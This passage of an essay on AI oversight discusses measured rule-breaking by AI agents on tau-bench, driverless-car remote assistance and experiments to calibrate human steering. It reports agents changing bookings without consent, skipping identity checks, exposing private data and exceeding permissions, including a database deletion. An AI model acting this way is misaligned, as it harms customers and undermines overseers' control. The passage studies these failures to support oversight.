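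Rabanser and colleagues therefore check the whole record of a task, not just its result. On tau-bench, they used GPT-4o to flag runs in which an agent changed bookings without the customer's consent, skipped identity checks, bent the policy under pressure, exposed private data or handled the wrong amount of money. Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in 64% of runs, compared with about 5% for GPT-5.2 and 6% for GPT-5.5. Each company's newest models generally did best.

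This is good evidence that training has made agents better at following rules, but the measure combines both kinds of failure. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, which is often an arithmetic mistake. The remaining violations were not all trivial. On a scale where a low-severity violation counts 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a high one 1, GPT-5.5's violations averaged 0.6, though it broke rules in too few runs for that average to be precise. GPT-4o also assigned these scores, and Rabanser and colleagues want people to validate such verdicts in future work.

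They think such tests could have revealed the weaknesses in Operator and Replit's assistant before release. But they studied ordinary tasks and accidental faults, not attacks or worst cases. They warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated and still pursue aims its user does not share.

The two kinds of failure require different steering. If an assistant miscalculates payments, an insurer can let it work alone once it has stopped making mistakes on a large enough sample. If the assistant sometimes exceeds its permissions, the insurer needs to restrict what it can do and make sure someone can stop it. Reviewing the finished work is not enough, because by then the assistant may already have deleted a database.

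### Cars without a driver

Driverless taxis can still need human guidance. Companies keep remote staff whom a car can contact when it cannot determine how to proceed, for example at a blocked junction.

The amount of help needed depends on how often the cars request it and how long each request takes. Suppose 1,000 cars each request help once every two hours, and each request takes three minutes. On average, 25 people are then busy, whereas ordinary taxis would need 1,000 drivers. If better software halves the requests, the average falls to about 13. But if a power cut disables the traffic lights and 200 cars request help at once, 25 people will need 24 minutes to answer them all. The company has to employ enough people for such peaks or design the cars to wait safely.

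A good crash record would show that self-driving cars are safe with the help of their remote staff, but not that they could manage without it. People also still have to evaluate the record by deciding which crashes count and which human drivers, roads and weather make a fair comparison.

A company can assess its rate of less serious crashes sooner than its rate of deaths. For a type of crash 100 times as common as deaths, it would need 2.75 million miles without one, instead of the 275 million miles without a death that Kalra and Paddock calculated. But fewer of the less serious crashes do not guarantee fewer deaths, because different faults may cause the two.

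### What would settle the question

An insurer that uses an AI assistant to decide claims could randomly assign similar claims to different amounts of steering. On some, an examiner would approve every decision. On others, she would check the work at fixed intervals, or only when the assistant referred a decision to her. On the rest, the assistant would work alone, with limits on what it could pay or refuse. Independent examiners would then count the errors that got through and assess the harm they caused. The insurer would repeat the experiment with each new model, using claims of the same difficulty. If the difference in errors and harm between steered and unsteered claims shrank towards zero, better models would need less steering for that work.

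The experiment is practical only when the system's reliability is modest. The insurer needs about 4,700 claims in each group to detect that steering cuts the error rate from 1% to 0.5%, but about 470,000 in each group to detect a cut from 0.01% to 0.005%.

Researchers could test the constant-hazard model more easily with short tasks. If an agent succeeds on half of ten-hour tasks, the model predicts that it will succeed on 99% of nine-minute tasks, or fail about ten out of 1,000. If it failed 50, the model would overestimate the agent's reliability, and people would have to check on the agent more often than the model implies.

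Researchers need a separate test for whether models act without permission. They could set tasks in which the quickest route breaks a rule and a slower one does not, then count how often successive models break the rule. They would have to hide any sign of a test, such as the folder names that identified GAIA. If the rate did not fall as the models became more capable, further gains in skill would not justify giving them more freedom.
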